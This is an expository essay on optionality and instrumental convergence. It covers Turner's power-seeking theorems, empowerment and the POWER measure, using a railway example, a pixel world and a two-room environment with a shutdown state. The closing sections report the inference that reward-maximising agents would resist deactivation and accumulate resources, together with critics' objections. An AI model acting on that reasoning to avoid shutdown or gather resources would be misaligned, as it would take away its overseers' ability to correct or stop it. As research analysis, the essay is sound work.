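# Optionality and instrumental value: how the futures an agent can reach affect the utility it can obtain

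## Reachable futures and why more of them cannot hurt an ideal agent

Optionality means having more than one future still open. A person with savings and no fixed plans has more of it than a person who has just signed a ten-year lease. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, treats optionality mainly as instrumentally valuable, which means it is worth having because it helps to bring about something else. The usual comparison is with money, which people with very different wants all accept even though hardly anyone wants banknotes for their own sake.

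An agent that gains an option and loses none should be able to do at least as well as before, because it doesn't have to use the new one. Under the right conditions this is a theorem with a one-line proof. The conditions are demanding, though, and most of the interesting questions about optionality come from dropping one of them.

### A ticket and a day pass

Suppose Maria has a free Saturday and lives on a railway line that runs from the coast to a city with a museum. She is the *agent*, the one who observes and acts. At breakfast she sees that the day is either dry, with probability 0.7, or wet, with probability 0.3. Then she takes a train.

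An *observation history* is the complete sequence of an agent's observations, here from waking up to going to bed. For simplicity, we consider only four histories, in which Maria goes to the beach or the museum on a dry or wet day. Her *utility function* assigns a number to each history: 1 for the dry beach, 0.2 for the wet beach, and 0.6 for the museum in either weather. She is an ideal agent, meaning that she always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities.

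A *policy* is a rule for what she does in every situation she may meet, such as "coast if dry, museum if wet". Since she does not control the weather, a policy usually leaves more than one history possible, so it gives her a *lottery*, a probability distribution over histories. Her *reachable set* is the set of all lotteries she can get by following some policy.

If Maria has a single ticket to the coast and is certain to travel, her reachable set contains one lottery, with an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. A day pass for the whole line gives her four policies.

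| Policy with the day pass | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Coast in any weather | 0.76 |
| Museum in any weather | 0.60 |
| Coast if dry, museum if wet | 0.88 |
| Museum if dry, coast if wet | 0.48 |

She follows the third, so the pass is worth 0.12 more to her than the ticket. Two of the new policies are worse than the one she already had, but they do not harm her because she does not follow them. She could also toss a coin between policies, but a mixture is never better than the best policy in it. The whole 0.12 comes from seeing the weather before she picks a train. Economists call this option value, the expected gain from being able to choose after learning more.

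### The basic inequality

Write S for a reachable set and EU(l) for the expected utility of a lottery l. The value of the set is the value of the best thing in it:

V(S) = the largest EU(l) among all lotteries l in S.

Now let S′ be a second reachable set that contains everything in S and perhaps more. Then

V(S′) ≥ V(S), for every utility function.

The best lottery in S is also in S′, so the best lottery in S′ cannot be worse. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses the same definition for finite decision trees, where a best lottery always exists. If a set has infinitely many lotteries and no best one, the inequality still holds with the least upper bound of their utilities in place of the maximum.

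The inequality holds for every utility function, so extra options never make an ideal agent worse off, but the "≥" means they may not make it better off either. For a second traveller, who dreads museums and likes the beach even better in the rain, the day pass is worth exactly as much as the ticket, and she would not pay extra for it.

Choices quite unlike buying train tickets can also have this nested form. Tarsney gives survival as an example. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever the world does without it. An agent that survives can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can get others too. Free information is similar. An agent that learns something can always act as though it had not, so learning takes no lottery away. Both examples need some idealisation, since a living agent that does nothing still takes up room and other people still react to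 it, but they show how widely this simple arithmetic applies.

### What makes the agent ideal

Many people deny that having more choices is always at least as good as having fewer. Class notes from Pomona College give the everyday argument that you can decline an option you do not want, so having it cannot make you worse off. They then report that the philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejects this conclusion. The essay *Harmful Options* starts from psychological research on how more choices can make people less happy, and contrasts this with the intuition that a rational agent offered something worse can carry on as before.

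Both sides can accept the inequality itself, which is a fact about sets and their maxima. Applying it can go wrong if the situation with more options doesn't contain all the old lotteries, or if the agent doesn't end up with the best lottery available.

If the day pass costs twelve pounds more than the ticket, then "dry beach, twelve pounds poorer" is a different history from "dry beach", and the pass's set no longer contains the ticket's lottery. Delay has the same effect. If Maria has to queue for the pass and misses the morning, she cannot get the long day at the beach that the ticket offered. Such drawbacks are easy to overlook. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that adopting a better technology also involves learning to use it and fitting it in with existing technology.

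Tarsney quotes the philosopher Gallow, who thinks that assuming costs away makes the subject trivial: "Cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable", just because of what "cost-free" means. Tarsney grants that his results of this kind are elementary, but he replies that an agent who does strictly better with the larger set will also accept some cost or run some risk to get it, which is a substantive prediction about behaviour. That seems right, but any real case requires comparing the gain with the cost, and the inequality gives only the sign of the gain, not its size.

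The nesting can also fail because other people react to an agent's options. Suppose a friend at the coast would hold lunch for Maria if he knew she had to come, but makes other plans when he hears that she has a day pass. She can still go to the coast, but the trip no longer includes lunch. Bostrom describes a commercial version, in which an agent misses good deals because its partners cannot trust it to keep its word, and so has reason to bind itself. The inequality applies only if nobody else reacts to the size of the set.

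Maria herself may also care what else she could have chosen. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, examines the standard liberal claim that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, not only for what it gets us. If the claim is right, going to the beach is a better outcome when Maria could have gone elsewhere than when the beach was the only destination. An extra option can also make the outcome worse, if thinking about the museum she passed up spoils her afternoon. *Do we have too much choice* names several philosophers, including Dworkin, who hold or seem to assume that choice beyond some sufficient level adds nothing to wellbeing or autonomy, and mentions the worry that it may even make people worse off. Neither effect can arise in the simple model, because utility there depends only on what happens and not on what else might have happened.

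The remaining assumptions concern whether the agent gets the maximum at all. Choosing must take no time or effort. A traveller with a thousand possible destinations and ten minutes before the train leaves will find the best one only by luck. Thinking uses resources for everyone, and Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and digests part of its own brain when thinking is no longer worth the resources. The agent must also know what its options are worth. The argument in *Harmful Options* depends on the agent knowing that the new alternative is worse. If Maria wrongly believes that the museum is open on Saturdays, having the pass may lead her to go there and miss a day at the beach. The inequality guarantees only that, judged by her beliefs at breakfast, she does at least as well with the pass as with the ticket.

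Finally, whoever chooses later must have the same utility function as whoever keeps the options open now. Tarsney assumes agents who are certain that their utilities will not change, but people often lack this certainty. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child and expects to value the child for its own sake later, but does not particularly do so yet. Or suppose that on Friday Maria wants to see a museum exhibition, but knows that on Saturday morning she will want only to lie on the beach. With a pass, she would decide on Saturday and choose the beach, so by Friday's standards a museum-only ticket is the better purchase.

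### Instrumental convergence

The idea that very different goals favour the same means appears in the literature on artificial intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them.

Bostrom, a philosopher, credits Omohundro's work as pioneering and calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He holds that attaining certain things makes an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner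 urge. He points out that filing tax returns serves many human goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this thesis combines the claim that certain things would help with many goals with the claim that many agents will in fact pursue those things. The second claim does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad has many uses for money, for example, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The basic inequality can support only the first claim. Other things being equal, a larger reachable set is worth at least as much to an ideal agent, but how much the agent would give up for it depends on the utility function.

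Bostrom's wording is also weaker than the inequality in one respect, since he writes of a wide range of goals and the inequality holds for every utility function. He could hardly have claimed more, because most real choices open some futures and close others. Tarsney concedes that real agents will rarely if ever face two options where one includes every future reachable from the other.

### Sets that do not nest

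The inequality does not apply if Maria instead chooses between a ticket to the coast and a pass, at the same price, that covers ten inland towns but not the coast. The pass offers more destinations, but its lotteries do not include the ticket's lottery. If she wants to go to the coast most, the ticket is better, even if the pass is extended to a hundred inland towns.

So when neither set of futures contains the other, we cannot prove that one is better for every utility function, but at best for *most* of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved results of this kind for agents that move between states and collect rewards. In their leading example, an agent can go left or right, and the right side contains a copy of the left side, made of different states, with something added. More reward functions favour going right than going left. But,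 as the authors note, an agent whose only reward is in the first state on the left should go left.

Whether "most" goals favour the pass depends on how we count goals. The usual method, relabelling, keeps the list of utilities fixed and changes which outcome gets which utility. Of all the ways to assign eleven different utilities to the coast and the ten inland towns, one in eleven gives the coast the highest utility, and the other ten in eleven favour the pass. This method weights all possible goals equally, so it doesn't measure how common each goal is among actual travellers, many of whom do want to go to the coast.

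### How fast the gain shrinks

Counting shows how often the larger set offers more utility, but not how much more. Calculating that requires a distribution of utilities, and the simplest makes them independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent can choose any one of n outcomes and get it for certain. The highest utility is below x only if all n utilities are below x, which has probability xⁿ. The density of the highest utility is therefore n·xⁿ⁻¹, and its average is the integral of n·xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1). Turner and colleagues use the first two values, 1/2 for one outcome and 2/3 for two.

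| Outcomes to choose from | Expected utility of the best | Expected gain from one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| 2 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |
| 3 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 1/20 = 0.050 |
| 10 | 10/11 ≈ 0.909 | 1/132 ≈ 0.008 |
| 100 | 100/101 ≈ 0.990 | 1/10,302 ≈ 0.0001 |

The last column can be explained by considering an eleventh outcome. It is the best one time in eleven, and when it is, it beats the previous best by 1/12 on average, so the expected gain is 1/132. For an agent that already has a hundred outcomes, even a tiny fee for one more would exceed the expected gain. In the railway example, a choice among the ten inland towns is worth 10/11 on average and the coast is worth 1/2. This is a large difference, but the first five towns account for about four fifths of it.

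How quickly the gains shrink depends on the distribution of utilities. If utilities follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has no upper limit, the nth outcome adds 1/n on average, so the gains still shrink but their total grows without limit. Whether the utilities are independent matters at least as much. Ten beaches on the same stretch of coast count as ten outcomes, but if Maria values them all equally, whatever that value turns out to be, the best of the ten is worth 1/2 on average, the same as one beach.

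## An agent that flips pixels: counting observation histories

A day pass adds only a few outcomes to a ticket, and Maria can consider each of them. An agent that acts many times in a row has far more futures, and one early move can rule out nearly all of them. In 2021 Alexander Turner, who was first author on the paper with the left-or-right example, devised a toy world in which we can count the futures with and without such a move.

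The agent watches a black-and-white screen through a webcam and acts 50 times. Each action flips the color of one pixel, and the agent then sees the new screen. If the agent flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning that its later actions don't affect what it observes. If it flips any other pixel first, it keeps control until the end, even if it flips pixel 1 later.

This world is deterministic, so each policy leads to exactly one observation history, and the reachable set is a list of those histories.

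### What each first move leaves

Let the screen have k pixels, and suppose the agent safely flips pixel 2 first. It then has k choices for each of its 49 remaining actions, which makes k⁴⁹ possible sequences of actions. These produce k⁴⁹ different observation histories, because successive screens differ only in the pixel the agent flipped, so each history determines every action. After the fatal move there are just as many sequences of actions, but they all produce the same history.

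A screen of 100 by 100 pixels has k = 10⁴, so the safe move leaves 10⁴ˣ⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ histories, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Even this enormous difference doesn't prove that the agent should survive. The screens differ after the first move, so the two lists have no history in common and the basic inequality does not apply. We can only count how many utility functions favour each move.

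### Swapping utilities on a small screen

For example, an agent might act three times on a 2 by 2 grid of pixels. If it flips pixel 2 first, it has two actions left with four choices each, so it can still reach 4 × 4 = 16 histories, S1 to S16. If it flips pixel 1 first, it can reach only one history, D.

If a utility function makes D strictly better than all sixteen S histories, an agent with that function should die. Swapping the utilities of D and S1 gives a relabelling of the function, since the list of utilities stays the same. S1 now has the highest of the 17 utilities, so an agent with the new function should flip pixel 2. Swapping the utility of D with that of any other S history also gives a function that favours flipping pixel 2. Every function that favours dying therefore has sixteen such relabellings that favour surviving.

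Each function that favours surviving comes from at most one function that favours dying, so we don't count it twice. After the swap, only one of the 17 histories has the highest utility, and we can tell from that history which swap we made. Making the same swap again brings back the original function.

So for any utility function, at least sixteen of its relabellings favour surviving for each one that favours dying. Dying is strictly better under at most 1/17 of the relabellings, and surviving is at least as good under the other 16/17 or more.

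The word "weakly" covers ties. Suppose two of the 17 histories have utility 1 and the other fifteen have utility 0. There are 136 ways to place the two 1s. In 120 of them, both fall on S histories, and surviving is strictly better. In the remaining 16, D has one of the 1s and an S history has the other, so the agent can do equally well either way. The agent therefore weakly prefers survival under all 136 relabellings, but strictly prefers it under only 15/17 of them. An agent that is indifferent between all histories has no reason to avoid pixel 1. If no two utilities are equal, the agent strictly prefers survival under exactly 16/17 of the relabellings.

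Turner and colleagues use the same kind of swap for reward functions. They call the set of all relabellings of a function its orbit, and a swap that undoes itself when repeated an involution. They need only one involution to show that at least as many members of the orbit favour the option with more futures as oppose it. They left open whether a million involutions would mean a stronger tendency than one. In the pixel world, the tendency does grow with the number of involutions. One swap shows only that at least half of the relabellings weakly prefer survival, whereas n swaps, each exchanging D with a different history, raise that lower bound to n/(n+1).

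The figure of 16/17 compares pixel 2 with pixel 1. Pixels 3 and 4 are also safe first moves with 16 histories each, so the agent has 48 surviving histories in total. For at least 48/49 of relabellings, some safe move is at least as good as the fatal one.

### Larger screens and partial control

On the large screen the same argument gives 10¹⁹⁶ swaps, so at most one relabelling in 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 makes dying strictly better than flipping pixel 2. But the average gain from surviving hardly grows. With independent uniform utilities, as in the railway example, it rises from 16/17 − 1/2, or about 0.44, on the small screen to just under 0.5 on the large one.

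The argument also works when the bad first move takes away only part of the agent's control. Suppose that after flipping pixel 1 first, the agent stays alive but can flip only pixels 1 and 2. On the small screen it can then reach 2 × 2 = 4 histories, against 16 with full control. The sixteen can be split into four blocks of four. If a utility function makes the best restricted history strictly better than everything else, swapping the four restricted histories with any one block moves the best history into that block. Each function that favours the restriction therefore comes with four that favour full control, so full control does at least as well under 4/5 or more of the relabellings.

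With 50 steps, the restricted agent keeps 2⁴⁹ histories, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. On the large screen, it gives up a set about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ times as large as the one it keeps. Turner puts the ratio at 10¹⁸², which is slightly too high because he rounds 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴. The difference doesn't change the conclusion that an agent with hundreds of trillions of futures left has still lost nearly all of them, and that almost every relabelling favours avoiding the loss.

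### What the utility function is about

So far the agent's utility has depended only on what it observes. If its utility function instead assigns numbers to action-observation histories, which also include the agent's actions, the tendency to survive disappears.

This is because a dead agent can still choose actions, even though they have no effect. After flipping pixel 1 on the small screen, it can try to flip pixel 3 and then pixel 4, or the reverse. The screen looks the same in both cases, but the record of actions differs. There are sixteen such records that start with pixel 1 and sixteen that start with pixel 2. If we pair each record from the first group with one from the second and swap the utilities in every pair, any function for which pixel 1 is strictly better becomes one for which pixel 2 is strictly better, and the same swap turns it back. The relabellings therefore include equal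 numbers of both kinds of function. If we draw the utility of every action-observation history at random, the best behaviour follows no predictable pattern, and Turner compares it to random twitching.

An agent with such a utility function can still care whether it dies. Some functions over action-observation histories ignore actions. A function of this kind gives all sixteen dead records the same utility, because they look the same on the screen, and the earlier argument applies to it. But most ways of relabelling action-observation histories give these records different utilities, and the relabelled function no longer ignores actions. The strong result therefore depends on shuffling utilities only among things the agent can observe.

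A narrower kind of utility function, which depends only on the last screen, gives a result in between. Turner gets this case by treating the pixel world as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a reward, and the agent's utility is its average reward per step. Because the agent stays in its final state forever, the rewards on the way there don't affect its long-run average.

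For the 2 by 2 screen and 50 steps, Turner counts one final state after dying and 2⁴ = 16 after surviving, since each of the four pixels can be black or white. Surviving therefore leads to 16/17 of the final states. However, the agent has to flip exactly one pixel at each step, which changes the number of black pixels from even to odd or from odd to even. After 50 flips, that number must have the same parity as at the start, so only 8 of the 16 screens seem reachable, which would make the share 8/9. All 16 would be reachable if the agent could also choose to flip nothing.

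The table compares the three kinds of utility function for this screen, with 50 steps and a forced flip at each.

| Utility depends on | Futures after pixel 2 | Futures after pixel 1 | Relabellings that weakly prefer pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observation history | 4⁴⁹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 1 | All but at most one in 3.2 × 10²⁹ |
| The final screen | 8 | 1 | At least 8/9 |
| The action-observation history | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | At least 1/2, with as many strictly for as strictly against |

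When only the final screen matters, all histories with the same ending must have the same utility, so there are only nine utilities to shuffle. How much this weakens the result depends on the size of the screen. With 100 by 100 pixels, the agent can still reach about 1.5 × 10¹³³ final screens, because 49 flips rarely hit the same pixel twice and most of the reduction comes from ignoring their order. The ratio is far smaller than 10¹⁹⁶ to 1 but still very large.

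Turner concluded from the comparison that giving an ideal planner a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving it a random reward function. In 2023 he added a warning that he still thought the technical claims were correct, but considered them irrelevant in practice to making AI systems safe. He argued that real systems do not follow optimal policies and that the rewards used to train a system are not its goals. The pixel example was derived for ideal agents and is therefore best read as a result about them.

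### Who decides what counts as a different future?

The counts depend on which futures we treat as different, and critics have objected that this makes the results arbitrary. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost can catch the player and end the game. Most reward functions favour staying alive if we describe the end of the game as one state, but favour getting caught immediately if we describe it as an astronomically large number of different states, since getting caught then seems to offer more possible futures.

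Turner replied that the onlooker cannot choose the description. An agent's observations and actions each have a definite form. For example, it might receive a camera image and send a number between 1 and 10. These forms, together with how the world works, determine which histories the agent can bring about. The claim that the end of the game is really a vast number of states is about the agent's inputs, so we can check it, and it is false for the ordinary game.

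The agent must also be able to choose between the extra futures. If the webcam shows one of a million patterns at random after the fatal move, the agent has a million possible observation histories but can bring about only one lottery over them, so it has no more control than before. A finer description doesn't change the ratio if it applies equally to both sides. If it splits every future into two that the agent can choose between, the small screen has 32 histories against 2, which is still 16 to 1.

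This seems to me a good answer to the charge that anyone can get any result by redescribing the same agent.

It leaves open what happens when designers build the agent differently. Suppose the webcam also shows a small panel with a lamp for each pixel, which lights up to record every attempted flip, even after the agent has died. The agent can now observe its own actions. On the small screen, it can reach sixteen observation histories after either first move, so the tendency to survive disappears.

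One critic made this point by adding a log of the agent's actions to a large and realistic world in which the log affects nothing else. It would be strange if such a minor addition removed the reasons for staying alive. Turner accepted the mathematical result that there is no tendency to favour survival among all goals that may depend on both the world and the log. But he pointed out that goals which ignore the log favour survival as much as before, and that the goals people want to give an agent are highly structured. He also thought the log was odd because, unlike a security camera in the same room, it has to keep recording the agent's choices after the agent has been destroyed.

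The log is less odd in a reversible world, where each complete state determines how it came about. As Turner notes, an agent that observes the complete state of such a world can in effect work out all its past actions without a log. If the agent sees only part of the state, the tendency can return.

The agent's inputs and outputs therefore determine what it can bring about, but not which goals we should count. Two agents with the same webcam can have different goals, such as one caring about the screen and the other about the lamps.

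The swapping argument can also fail to apply for a more technical reason, which is randomness in the environment. Suppose that flipping pixel 1 also turns on an orange or a purple light, chosen at random, while flipping pixel 2 turns on a red, green or blue one. Every policy that starts with pixel 1 then leads to one of two equally likely histories, and every policy that starts with pixel 2 leads to one of three. Swapping histories cannot turn two equally likely outcomes into three, so the argument does not apply, however many policies start with each pixel. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can similarly make their own theorems hard to apply.

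### Empowerment

Researchers who study artificial agents and living organisms have used a closely related count for a different purpose. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted to avoid designing a new utility function for every task. In *Empowerment*, they proposed a single measure for any agent that can sense and act, the information-theoretic capacity of its "actuation channel".

The idea is to treat the agent as someone sending messages to its own future sensors. It chooses actions, the world turns them into sensor readings, and empowerment is the largest amount of information about the actions that the readings can carry. If A stands for the actions and S for the later sensor reading, then

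empowerment = the largest value of H(S) − H(S | A), over all ways of choosing A at random.

H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. In a world without chance or noise, the actions determine the reading, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all N possible readings are equally likely, and then equals log₂ N. Empowerment in such a world is therefore the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) also states.

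We can apply this to the 2 by 2 screen after the first move, with 49 actions to go.

| Situation after the first move | Empowerment over the final screen | Empowerment over the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | log₂ 8 = 3 bits | log₂ 4⁴⁹ = 98 bits |
| Only pixels 1 and 2 usable | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | log₂ 2⁴⁹ = 49 bits |
| Dead | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

The original definition uses only the state at the end of a sequence of actions, which gives the 3 bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that one can generalise it to sequences of states, which gives the 98 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that the value for the whole sequence can never be smaller, because the sequence includes the final state. That paper also allows the agent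 to choose each action based on what has happened so far, instead of fixing all of them in advance. This makes no difference in the pixel world, since the agent can predict everything it will see.

These bits can be converted into the shares from the relabelling argument. In a world without chance, a first move that leaves d more bits than another leaves 2ᵈ times as many futures, so it is no worse than the other under at least 2ᵈ/(2ᵈ + 1) of relabellings. A difference of 3 bits gives 8/9, as in the comparison of final screens. The scale is logarithmic, so an agent restricted to two pixels keeps half of its 98 bits but only one in 2⁴⁹ of its histories.

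Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their overview *Empowerment*, explain why such a number might be worth having. In their example, most people say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have not compared their possible lives with and without one. Salge and colleagues suggest that people rely on a rough sense of being prepared, and they offer empowerment as a way to measure it. Zero empowerment, the lowest value, means that the agent has no influence on anything it can perceive, which they treat as equivalent to death.

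They also hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal, though they say existing work does not yet establish this. The relabelling argument gives the idea some support, since a state with more reachable observations is better for more relabelled goals, but it does not show that organisms have goals of the relevant kind.

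Empowerment includes only the influence an agent can perceive, so it depends on the agent's sensors, as the relabelling result does. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* makes this dependence explicit by including a sensor that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. If the pixel agent's sensor shows only pixel 1 of the final screen, its empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1, although it can still do everything it could before.

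The measure also ignores what the agent wants, which it must do to apply to every task. It assigns 1 bit to Maria's day pass and 0 bits to the ticket, and it assigns the same values for the traveller who dreads museums.

Turner and colleagues raise different problems. Computing empowerment requires choosing how many steps ahead to look, and the definition provides no principled way to choose. In particular, it doesn't account for how much the agent discounts later rewards. They describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on a value as that number grows.

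Their other example concerns choices along the way. Imagine two railway networks, each with two towns where Maria can have lunch and two where she can have dinner. In the first network, each lunch town has a train to only one dinner town, a different one for each. In the second, both lunch towns have trains to both dinner towns. In either network, Maria can reach two towns in one step and two towns in two steps, so her empowerment is 1 bit in every case. But in the second network she can combine her favourite lunch with her favourite dinner, whatever they are, while in the first she may have to give up one of them.

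Counting whole trips instead of final towns removes this problem, since the first network allows two trips and the second allows four. Turner and colleagues suggest a similar fix, in which empowerment measures the agent's influence on the whole sequence of states. They still prefer their own measure, POWER, which averages, over many reward functions, the best value an agent can obtain, and so accounts for what the reachable states could be worth.

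## Two rooms and a shutdown state: reachable states in a Markov decision process

Turner and colleagues introduced POWER with an environment small enough to work out by hand, in which an agent chooses between two rooms and shutting down. The agent collects rewards along the way, so a description of its reachable states must include when it can reach each one.

### The environment

The agent leaves the start state with its first move and can never return. From then on it moves as follows.

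| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | Left entrance, right entrance, shutdown |
| Left entrance | L1, L2 |
| L1 | L1, L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| Right entrance | R1, R2 |
| R1 | R1, R2 |
| R2 | R1, R2 |
| Shutdown | Shutdown |

The rooms differ only in which states the agent can stay in. In the right room it can stay in either R1 or R2 indefinitely. In the left room it can stay in L1, but from L2 it has to go back to L1.

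This is a Markov decision process, like the one for the pixel world's final screens. In Markov decision processes generally, chance may also affect the next state. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest value.

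It helps to separate what the agent does from what it wants. The *visit distribution* of a policy records how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted:

f(x) = the sum over t of γᵗ × (probability of being in state x after t steps).

Suppose the agent is in L1 and γ is 1/2. If it stays there, f(L1) is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is 2. If it alternates between L1 and L2, f(L1) is 4/3 and f(L2) is 2/3. The total is 2 in both cases because the agent is in exactly one state at each step, so the discounts add up to the same total under every policy. To find the value of a policy, we multiply each f(x) by the reward R(x) and add the results.

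The visit distributions that an agent can produce from a state describe its options there without reference to any goal. From L1 there are two, staying and alternating between L1 and L2. From R1 there are three, because the agent can also move to R2 and stay. Alternating between R1 and R2 is never better than staying in whichever has the higher reward, so we can ignore it. In the left room, alternating can be the best choice when L2 has the higher reward, because the agent can only be there every other step.

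### Computing POWER

Write V*(s) for the value of an optimal policy from state s. Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of V*(s) − R(s) over reward functions.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The remaining total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor in front turns it into a weighted average reward per step, starting with the next step.

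Let the rewards of all states be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state the agent receives the same reward forever, so its average reward per step is that reward, and POWER is 1/2.

From R1, the agent can go to whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward and stay there. Its average reward per step is then the higher of two uniform rewards, so POWER at R1 is the expected value of that maximum, 2/3.

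For L1, call the rewards of L1 and L2 x and y. If x is higher, the agent stays and gets x per step. If y is higher, it alternates, starting with L2. The visits to L2 then have weights proportional to 1, γ², γ⁴ and so on, and the visits to L1 have weights proportional to γ, γ³, γ⁵ and so on, so the average per step is (y + γx)/(1 + γ). Both cases fit the formula

(the higher of x and y, plus γx)/(1 + γ),

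which reduces to x when x is the higher. Since the higher reward is 2/3 on average and x is 1/2 on average, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.588, compared with 0.5 for shutdown and 0.667 for the right room. The room entrances have the same POWER as L1 and R1. With eight states, a state's POWER cannot exceed 8/9, the average of the highest of eight rewards. A state has this maximum POWER if the agent can go from it to any state in one step and stay there.

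These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If the distribution contains only a reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, shutdown has the highest POWER. POWER also has little to do with power over other people. Thorstad points out that an agent can seek POWER to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

### When one set of options contains a copy of another

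The right room seems to offer everything the left room does and more, although the rooms share no states. Turner and colleagues make this precise by swapping the entrances, L1 and R1, and swapping L2 with R2. Every path through the left room then becomes a possible path through the right room, with the same timing. The agent can also stay in R2, which no path on the left matches.

In symbols, let F(s, a) be the set of visit distributions that the agent can produce from s by starting with action a. F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, b) if there is an involution φ, again a swap of states, such that

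φ·F(s, b) ⊆ F(s, a).

Let P(a) be the probability that a is optimal in s when we draw the reward function from some distribution D. The theorem is that if F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, b), and the condition below holds, then for every D and every γ from 0 to 1,

the number of relabellings of D with P(a) > P(b) ≥ the number with P(a) < P(b).

The proof uses the same swapping argument as in the pixel world. Since D can consist of a single reward function, the result covers individual goals as well as uncertainty about goals. Relabelling does not change the distribution of independent uniform rewards, so in that case the theorem directly implies that going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left.

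The condition is that the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking a or b, or an action with exactly the same effects. It would fail if two side doors led from the start straight to R1 and R2. An agent that wants to live in the right room would then usually take a side door, and would use the main entrance only if it liked the entrance itself. Going left could then be optimal more often than going right, even though the right room still contains a copy of the left. A companion result is that a also tends to lead to more POWER than b, provided the agent cannot return to s after taking b.

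Thorstad's restatement overstates the theorem by adding that it ranks shutdown below both rooms for every discount factor. An agent that shuts down reaches its final state after one step, but an agent that enters a room must first spend a step in an entrance where it cannot stay, so neither room contains an exact copy of the shutdown path.

This difference can reverse the count. Take a reward function that gives 0 to one state and 1 to the other seven, and let γ be strictly between 0 and 1. Shutdown is optimal unless the 0 falls on shutdown itself. Going left is not optimal if the 0 falls on the left entrance or on L1. So among the eight relabellings, two make shutdown optimal and going left not, and one does the reverse. If two states have reward 0, seven relabellings make shutdown optimal and going right not, and six do the reverse. Turner and colleagues use a different result for shutdown.

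### Where the agent ends up

That result concerns an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward per step, so one step in an entrance makes no difference. Only the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state matters. Turner and colleagues call these shares a recurrent state distribution, which is the limit of (1 − γ)f as γ approaches 1.

From the start, the agent can spend all its time in L1, R1, R2 or shutdown. It can also divide its time equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2. We call the four states where it can stay *resting states*.

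The theorem compares two sets of long-run distributions, D₁ and D₂. If D₁ contains a relabelled copy of D₂, and neither involves any state that also appears in the other useful long-run distributions, then at least as many relabellings favour ending up in D₁ as in D₂. The route no longer has to match, so this result applies to many more environments. As a corollary, agents tend not to end up in a given resting state if they could choose another.

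In the two-room environment, shutdown is strictly best only if its reward is higher than those of L1, R1 and R2, which happens in at most a quarter of relabellings. If rewards are independent and uniform, the right room is best for about 47% of reward functions, the left room for 29% and shutdown for 24%. Most agents avoid shutdown, but choosing it is not rare here because there are so few alternatives. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) derives lower bounds on such tendencies and shows that they grow stronger as more power is at stake.

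The corollary restricts where an agent stays, but does not by itself forbid it from visiting other states. A robot that can idle in the middle of a room tends not to settle on that exact spot, but may well cross it. Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave it, so to end up anywhere else the agent has to avoid shutdown altogether.

Turner and colleagues infer from this that agents maximising average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The second claim goes well beyond the theorem. The two-room environment contains no other agents and no resources, and the agent itself can choose to shut down. Thorstad, following Gallow, objects that disempowering people might even remove options, since it leaves fewer agents to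 interact with.

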